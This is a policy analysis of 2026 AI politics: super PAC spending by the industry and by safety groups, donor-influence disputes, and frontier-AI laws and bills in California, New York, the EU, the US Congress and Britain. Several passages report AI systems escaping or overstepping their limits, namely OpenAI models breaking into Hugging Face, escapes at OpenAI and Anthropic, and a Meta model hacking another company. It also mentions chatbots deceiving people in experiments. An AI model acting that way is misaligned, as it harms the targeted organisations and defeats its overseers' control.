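A campaign group can spend money to elect its allies or to frighten politicians already in office. Frightening politicians is cheaper than funding allies in every race, because a few well-publicised defeats can worry hundreds of politicians who never face an advertisement themselves. In 2024 Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races, much of it against sceptics of cryptocurrency, and members of Congress noticed. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* argues that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC works in the same way, and that the threat alone is now enough. The post also predicts that the AI industry's version will succeed.

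Leading the Future copied Fairshake closely and hired one of its former advisers to help run the network. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), its advertisements would cover whatever voters in a district cared about, such as immigration or the economy, even if that wasn't AI. This makes sense if the aim is to pressure politicians on AI, which doesn't require persuading voters about it.

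Public First tried to counter the threat of industry spending by offering candidates who support AI regulation millions of dollars from another source. The Guardrails Alliance instead aimed to make AI money "politically toxic", so that candidates would be afraid to accept help from Leading the Future.

How much each side spent depends on who is counting.

| Count | What it covers | Pro-regulation side | Industry side |
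|---|---|---|---|
| Curi, 14 October | Safety groups and individual donors | $48 million | Not counted |
| Gage, 6 November | Super PAC spending in federal records | $44.4 million | $27.9 million |
| Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million for both sides together | Included in the $79 million |
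| NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* | Each network's own total | More than $63 million (Public First alone) | At least $54 million (Leading the Future alone) |

The networks' own totals are probably larger because they include state races and spending by non-profits, which don't appear in federal records of super PAC advertising. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. Meta had separately announced $65 million for state politics. Gage's figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, but the tracker uses public filings that anybody can check.

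By any of these counts, the pro-regulation side matched or outspent the industry, which few people would have predicted when Leading the Future announced $140 million in April. Some of that money had only been promised. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), and it ended the election with just over $20 million.

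Direct gifts to candidates get less attention than super PACs but may matter more. Candidates prefer them because they control how to spend the money and can pass it on to colleagues, but the law limits each donor to about $7,000. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a cause therefore needs a fairly large number of committed, well-off supporters, and AIPAC is so strong because it has them. Anthropic's staff are such a group. According to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Representative Jay Obernolte's campaign and second for Representative Ted Lieu's. The article presents these as company donations, but American companies can't give directly to candidates for Congress, and such rankings normally combine gifts from a firm's employees and its PAC.

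### The fight over one seat in Manhattan

The June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district tested both theories. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on all their primaries, so more than two-fifths of the money went to this race.

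Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Neither side had spent heavily to elect Lasher. On election night he told "the two big AI companies", "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). Public First's candidate had lost, and its spending had let Lasher treat the money from Anthropic's side as just another technology company's attempt to choose a congressman.

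The seat went from one supporter of AI regulation to another, so the result looks like a success for Leading the Future only if other politicians drew the intended lesson. But the main effect was to mobilise its opponents. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't donate again. OpenAI had insisted throughout that Leading the Future didn't speak for the company, but Obsolete quotes a Washington policy strategist who says congressional offices routinely assumed that it did.

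Brockman's withdrawal is probably the largest concession that AI company employees won in 2026. Within about three months, they got an executive to give up a specific plan with a known price. They could do this because he needed them more than he needed Leading the Future.

After June the network became cautious. By late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. The exception was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million at the end of the campaign to try to elect the Republican Darline Graham to the Senate. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won in a state that hadn't elected a Democratic senator for more than two decades.

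### What the November results can tell us

Both sides claimed victory after the election, and each could cite figures.

| Group | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Backed 17 congressional candidates | 10 won |
| Leading the Future | Backed 48 congressional candidates | 41 won, with two races still uncalled |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed 5 candidates in the general election | All 5 lost |
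| Tomorrow Together, run by Democratic strategists | Opposed 6 candidates | All 6 lost |

Leading the Future has a higher success rate than Public First (85% against 59%), but it spread its money over many safe seats that its candidates would have won anyway. Gage slightly overstates its losses in writing that it lost every competitive general-election race it entered. It backed the winner in Florida's 25th district, where Public First backed the loser, and its candidate in a tight Senate race in Mississippi was still waiting for a result.

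The perfect record of the two groups that opposed candidates is also less impressive than it looks. Gage presents it as "11 for 11", but Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, is on both lists, so the groups had only ten targets. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than forty House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. In Husted's race, crypto groups alone spent $64 million against his opponent, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Since that much money from one industry didn't save his seat, the much smaller sums from AI groups are unlikely to have caused his defeat.

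Public First's results suggest the same thing. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law, while the Republicans it backed mostly lost. They all had the same donors and broadly the same position on AI, so party is the obvious explanation for the difference. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and this year voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

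The most interesting case is Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, because the wave can't account for his defeat. He lost to another Democrat, the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres, after Leading the Future had supported him and the Guardrails Alliance had attacked him for it. He was one of three candidates targeted by its $1.2 million advertising campaign (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). His defeat is consistent with the theory that AI money has become toxic, but also with voters in a very left-wing district choosing the more left-wing candidate. Shaunna Thomas, who runs the Guardrails Alliance, had said in October that the test would be whether people clearly understood AI money as a central reason for a candidate's defeat, and nobody has shown that they did in Gomez's case.

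Polls don't settle it either. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but that question combined AI with local planning disputes over data centres. When the pollster David Shor asked about 39 issues in September, AI ranked 22nd, roughly level with crime. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes that ranking and Shor's comment that AI had risen as much in the previous week as in the whole previous year. AI may have kept rising until November, but it was still far from a top issue in September.

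Only a randomised comparison of similar districts would show whether the advertisements worked, and no campaign wants to withhold help from half the candidates it favours in an election year. Without one, Public First can fairly claim only that it supported several people who are now in Congress and know a lot about AI.

Helping a candidate win a seat also doesn't guarantee their vote. Byron Donalds accepted Leading the Future's help in Florida and then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Politicians on both sides can take the money and still please their voters, who in 2026 mostly wanted regulation.

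Blocking a federal AI law is easier than passing one, so the industry has an easier task than the advocates. A bill has to get through the House, through a Senate where it usually needs 60 of 100 votes, and past the president. Leading the Future can win by keeping 41 senators unconvinced or by getting a strong bill weakened. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded opponents that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Public First has to help build that majority, which must include Republicans, and most of the Republicans it backed lost.

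### What the election money doesn't ask for

Public First campaigns for transparency, safety and stronger oversight. The Guardrails Alliance wants stronger rules and less industry influence. None of the main election groups made backing a pause or a ban on superintelligence a condition of its support. The donors Curi spoke to said their main motive was to stop the industry from scaring candidates into silence, not to promote specific policies.

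Asking for little makes sense in an election, where a group needs many candidates to agree. As a result, the best-funded part of the movement asks for the least. A candidate can satisfy Public First by supporting independent tests and reports, which Anthropic also supports. PauseAI's demand, which would shut down much of Anthropic's research, is backed by roughly one dollar for every eighty that safety donors put into the midterms.

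Funding can shape advocacy groups' demands without anyone planning it. Large donors tend to prefer demands that could pass soon, and AI company employees are unlikely to give millions to shut down their own employers. Groups that want money from these donors can see which demands attract it.

### Does one donor network run the field?

Critics think somebody did plan it. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed in a long post on X that Anthropic and its backers profit from fear of AI. By his account, Moskovitz owns part of Anthropic and funds both the organisation that checks its models and journalists who write about AI doom, and the resulting coverage raises Anthropic's value. The post got nearly 5 million views. Protos, which reported on it, said it hadn't checked whether the claims were true.

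Some of the claims about money and personal ties are well supported. Moskovitz and Tuna moved Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025, as Forbes reported, and Moskovitz has confirmed that his foundation holds them. Coefficient's records list $3.7 million in grants to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher, and Tarbell says Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, he was once Dario Amodei's roommate. Dario Amodei says he isn't part of effective altruism.

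The size of the stake is an estimate. Forbes valued it at $500 million in November 2025 and later said it could be up to 0.8% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic reached in May, 0.8% would be worth more than $7 billion. But 0.8% is the upper limit of the estimate, and nobody has tested that valuation by selling so many shares.

Other parts of Bass's story are poorly supported. He says that Good Ventures and Coefficient support METR, but Protos cites no such grant. METR says it has never taken payment from companies for assessments that identify them, although it accepts free use of their models. Nobody has produced a METR report that its funding seems to have softened. Nor has anybody shown that frightening articles raise Anthropic's share price, which could just as easily fall if the articles lead to strict laws.

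Moskovitz replied that the shares bring him "no personal benefit" because they belong to the foundation. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, added that the shares hadn't gone to Coefficient. Both replies address whether Moskovitz is enriching himself, but they don't quite answer the charge about influence. A foundation has more to give away when its shares rise, so its staff may prefer not to damage the company that issued them. This is an ordinary conflict of interest, usually remedied by selling the shares or keeping the people who manage them away from the grants.

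The Stanford Review makes a broader accusation, that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to use the Hugging Face incident, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. Its most useful discovery is that the letter had organisational help from Encode and another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards. Much of the rest is a list of who once worked where. For example, it notes that one of Guidelight's leaders was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025, and that Longview received $17.9 million from the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. But that fund collapsed in 2022, before the Guidelight leader held the post. The Stanford Review also says that Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, but he is one of several founders, and another, Max Tegmark, has long been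 its president.

These links show that many people in AI safety know each other, read the same books and apply to the same funders, so they can react quickly to an event like Coxon's resignation. The links aren't evidence that a donor tells these people what to say, and they disagree on the central policy question. Tallinn led an early investment in Anthropic, but he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. That prohibition would stop Anthropic from building what it says it is building, so a network that existed to raise Anthropic's value would have no reason to include the institute.

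thezvi offers another reply, aimed at people who call the warnings marketing. AI companies discourage their own staff from talking publicly about extinction, and some of the most worried employees resign so that they can speak. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would be encouraging them. This is a fair point about the companies, though it doesn't say much about donors.

The charge may become stronger. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. When investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, Transformer calculated that the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion, based on estimates of the founders' stakes. The same calculation at May's valuation gives about $97 billion. Semafor quotes a larger estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets from the planned flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI together. These projections depend on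 share prices, and the founders could give most of the money to causes other than AI safety. But Semafor expects Coefficient to be one of the two main channels for the new philanthropy, and even a small fraction of it would be far more than AI safety groups have ever had.

A group hoping for some of that money would have a reason to stay polite about Anthropic and avoid demands that would wipe out the company's value. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who attacks people for working there, is unlikely to get any. The Future of Life Institute already has Buterin's gift, which came from cryptocurrency, so it can call for a ban on superintelligence without worrying about the effect on its endowment.

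## Which demands have become law?

Most of the demands that have become law are ones large donors favor, such as requiring developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed binding rules for developers of frontier AI. No legislature had passed a pause or a ban on superintelligence, although politicians in Washington and London had introduced bills.

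### California: a veto, then a weaker law

In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Outside groups can formally sponsor a bill in California, which usually means they help write it and lead the campaign for it. Three groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Californian arm of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

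SB 1047 specified most of what the 2023 pause letter had left open. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, and would have had to hire outside auditors every year.

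Wiener narrowed the bill in August 2024, largely at Anthropic's suggestion. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying in safety statements. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue a careless developer before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, but it passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

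Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it supports covering more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered. Newsom also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which was probably a more important reason for the veto.

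Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended openness, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, around those ideas. Encode and the Economic Security Project's Californian arm, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, a small policy group. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

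SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

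Wiener's bill no longer included the duty not to release a dangerous model or the shutdown requirement. It still required outside audits in the summer of 2025, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. A developer therefore chooses its own safety rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them. This is an improvement on the voluntary pledge that PauseAI accused Google of breaking, which carried no penalty, but a $1 million fine means little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

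OpenAI's models exposed another weakness in SB 53 when they broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, so a lawyer could argue that an incident like it falls outside all four.

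Newsom has since become more supportive of outside checks. In mid-September 2026 he signed an executive order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). He was one of several possible presidential candidates who released AI proposals that month.

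### New York copies California

Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, with support from Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The version the legislature passed that June was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

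Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace most of New York's RAISE Act with the text of California's SB 53. She signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to the California law. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, kept two provisions that SB 53 lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

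Bores's RAISE Act had already lost its strictest provision by the time Leading the Future campaigned against him. The campaign's size is easier to explain as a warning to other legislators than as a response to the law's requirements.

### The European Union goes furthest

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and contained no rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for such rules, arguing that the draft would put the legal burden on small firms that build products on a model and exempt the model's developer. This argument gave European businesses a reason to support a rule that safety advocates wanted for other reasons.

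ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew more attention to the gap than lobbying had. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of large models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect the French startup Mistral and the German startup Aleph Alpha. Negotiators agreed on a compromise in December 2023.

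Under the final text, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its developer can contest that. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Advocates did not get a requirement for official approval before release.

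A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, was one of the chairs for its safety section. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety section, and Meta refused. The duties took effect in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them by testing models itself, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law is by far the strongest that safety advocates have helped to shape.

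South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also sets special safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Safety campaigners had little to do with the law.

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

American advocates nearly lost the chance to regulate AI through state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if its clauses concern money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the clause so that states would have to pause enforcement to receive federal broadband funds.

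Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about children and about her state's protections for musicians, whose voices AI can copy. At the end of June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for both. She abandoned the deal a day later, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

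The margin overstates the opposition to the clause. Even Cruz voted to remove his own clause, because by then he had lost. The 47 Democrats and independents needed four Republicans to reach a majority of 51. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins had turned against the clause, and others had doubts. A slightly better offer to Blackburn might have saved it.

Safety groups deserve some of the credit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and others lobbied hard and helped bring together state legislators, child safety groups and unions. But those groups had little influence over the Republicans whose votes were in doubt. Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis had more, and they told their followers to call their senators. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also objected, mostly because they didn't want Washington to take away their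 powers, and the risk of human extinction was hardly a factor.

The populists and the governors therefore deserve most of the credit for the votes. The safety groups contributed expertise and some organising, and probably gained the most from the result. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act before the end of the year. Under the moratorium, either state would have had to choose between enforcing its law and receiving the broadband money.

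### The fight over state laws since then

The industry continued to seek preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In September 2025 a House Republican introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which would impose a temporary moratorium on certain state AI laws. The last recorded action on the bill is its referral to a dozen committees that December. Republican leaders also tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea after members of their own party objected.

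Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with his policy, challenge them in court and withhold some federal funding from states that keep them. The order spared certain subjects, including child safety, which had caused Cruz so much trouble in the Senate. It can make state laws expensive to keep, but the president can't override them himself. Only Congress or a court can, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considered too burdensome.

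Supporters of preemption say that companies can't follow fifty different sets of state rules. This argument has some merit for AI in hiring or insurance, where states have taken very different approaches. It is much weaker for frontier safety, because Hochul deliberately brought New York's rules into line with California's.

Leading the Future spent the 2026 midterms trying to elect a Congress that would pass a national standard. Instead, the Democrats won both houses and will take control in January 2027. A bill that only cancels state laws now has little chance. A deal that overrides state laws in exchange for some federal safety rules looks more likely. Safety groups would then have to decide how strong the federal rules must be to justify giving up the only American laws they have won.

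### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders had been moving towards a ban for some time. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to the construction of new AI data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement among the reasons for the bill. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also cites remarks by Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei that they would like to slow down if others did. Legislators can evidently use open letters and conditional promises years later, even when the companies do not act on them.

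Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that they justified the bill by citing the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic and a similar case in which a Meta model hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

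Sanders and Casar narrowed their bill's definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. The first version included systems that matched human performance. The later one, as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Under both versions, a system also qualifies if it could destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. The change makes it harder to argue that the bill already bans today's best models.

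The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate, temporary pause would apply to "advanced" AI. Hong Kong's The Standard describes this as any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the government could adjust each year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. Taken literally, the pause would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault.

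The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. Existing chatbots can deceive people in experiments, so a strict reading of that list would cover far more than superintelligence.

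Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a court action that forces them to dissolve.

As with other bans that end once a procedure is complete, the length of the pause would depend largely on who ran the procedure. A president could end the pause sooner by quickly filling the department's posts and adopting minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty for years.

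Casar told reporters that the bill was aimed at "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This was also what worried Coxon most. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and told the Associated Press that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

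Not every safety group wanted to go that far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Two months later his group joined the lawsuit asking a Californian judge to freeze AI development. That demand is hardly more measured, although a judge can lift an injunction more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

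Opponents outside the movement focused on what the country would lose. Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs (ITIF (2026)). In response to this sort of objection, Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs too. His reply works for specialised medical tools below the threshold, but less well if the breakthroughs come from the largest general-purpose models, as several AI companies expect.

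The bill's prospects improved slightly after the midterms. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original backers, called for Democrats to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda "on day 1". Both versions were still in committee and will expire with the current Congress in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. A Democratic committee chair can give it a hearing, which a Republican chair had no reason to do. But it would still need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. A ban is therefore very unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind.

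### Sobel's bill in Britain

The British bill defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state rather than by comparison with people. In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Alex Sobel's bill, a superintelligence is an AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court would therefore not have to decide what counts as human ability across most domains. But "circumvent" is broad, so a system that could reliably break into government networks might qualify without being especially good at anything else.

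Like MIRI, ControlAI doesn't rely on a definition by ability alone. Its draft also targets three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources**, starting with computing power. The largest suppliers would have to keep a register of customers, how much they used and what for.
- **Skills**, including hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons, when a system can do these things without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
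- **Accelerants**, starting with automated AI research, which would be a crime.

Most of the draft's practical effect would come through these precursors. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed a superintelligence could be imprisoned for life, as could anyone who deliberately improved one of the listed skills or automated AI research. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and courts would normally order forfeited models to be destroyed. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary industry code would be a defence.

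The clause on automated research has a loophole, however. It applies only where no person has approved the AI's objectives and methods before each important stage of the work, so a lab might comply by having an employee sign off each stage. The draft's rules for judging a system's skills disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on research has no similar wording.

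Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was set for 13 November, Stan reports. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that very few such bills become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Without the government's support, this one has almost no chance. Its purpose is to raise the issue and put pressure on ministers, which Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes as the usual function of private members' bills.

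There are signs that the pressure had some effect. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. The government's October clause on inspecting AI companies was one such measure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, is more ambitious. It lists ten gaps in British law, including compulsory incident reporting, independent checks on safety claims, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop dangerous development. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute.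 Such a bill would go further than SB 1047, and it at least has the backing of a cross-party committee.

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the most powerful AI models. It still hadn't introduced them under Starmer or his successor.

### Trump's agenda and Amodei's

The Trump administration wants fast development and voluntary cooperation. At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He has also ordered government documents to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. If officials comply, the government will call ordinary chatbots "super intelligence" too, and a law against superintelligence will have to rely entirely on its definition to make clear which systems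 it covers.

An executive order of June 2026 lets frontier developers voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Trump has since announced an "AI Force" and plans to appoint an AI czar. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models but includes measures against national security risks. The administration isn't entirely united, since Miotti quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But no administration policy would require companies to follow Vance's advice.

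Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a plan that falls between Trump's policy and the Sanders–Casar bill. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the plan includes the compulsory testing, waiting period and government power to block risky training that David Sacks called regulatory capture. It also includes risk assessments, auditing and independent evaluators, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The evaluators would work inside the labs. Advocates had demanded several of these measures in SB 1047, which Anthropic helped to weaken two years earlier.

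The main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop work on advanced systems until the government approved it, while Amodei's plan would let work continue, with delays, unless the government found a reason to stop it. That difference matters most if nobody can reliably tell whether a model is dangerous, which is roughly what the AI Security Institute told Burnham about much more capable systems. In that case the government might never find a reason, and its power to block training under Amodei's plan would depend on officials being willing to act on suspicion.

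Amodei's plan has a better chance of attracting Republicans, and it overlaps with what others already want. Andy Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before announcing his own principles, which also call for independent checks. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require federal testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and is meant to give Congress evidence for later rules. A more modest bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the government publish standards for using AI agents safely, which Common Dreams notes would be voluntary. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the pending oversight bills.

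Any of these could pass before a ban does. A federal law on testing and reporting would roughly match what California and the EU already have, and would probably come with a fight over whether California could keep its own law.

The table lists the main legal demands and how each had fared by early December 2026.

| Demand | Type | Main sponsors | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause in training above GPT-4 | Concrete | Future of Life Institute | No government imposed one | March 2023 |
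| California: no release of unreasonably dangerous models; shutdown ability; audits (SB 1047) | Both | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security Project | Vetoed | 29 September 2024 |
| EU: testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models | Concrete | Future of Life Institute, among many others | Law | In effect since August 2025 |
| EU: regulator that can test models and fine developers | Process-based | As above | Law | Powers since August 2026 |
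| US: removal of the moratorium on state AI laws | Concrete | Populist conservatives, governors, Democrats, child safety and AI safety groups | Won, 99 to 1 | 1 July 2025 |
| California: published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection (SB 53) | Concrete | Encode, Economic Security Project, Secure AI Project | Law | 29 September 2025 |
| California: outside audits (SB 53) | Process-based | As above | Cut before the final vote | September 2025 |
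| New York: no release of unreasonably dangerous models (RAISE Act) | Concrete | Bores and Gounardes, with Encode | Cut | December 2025 |
| New York: 72-hour incident reports and an oversight office (RAISE Act) | Both | As above | Law | Signed 19 December 2025 |
| US: halt to new AI data centres | Concrete | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Not passed | Proposed March 2026 |
| UK: emergency "kill switch" | Concrete | Sobel and Clement-Jones, with ControlAI | Refused; government proposed a narrower power | 2026 |
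| UK: binding regulation of the most powerful systems | Unspecified | ControlAI | No bill from the government | Promised 2024 |
| UK: ban on superintelligence | Concrete | Sobel, with ControlAI | Government opposed | Introduced 8 September 2026 |
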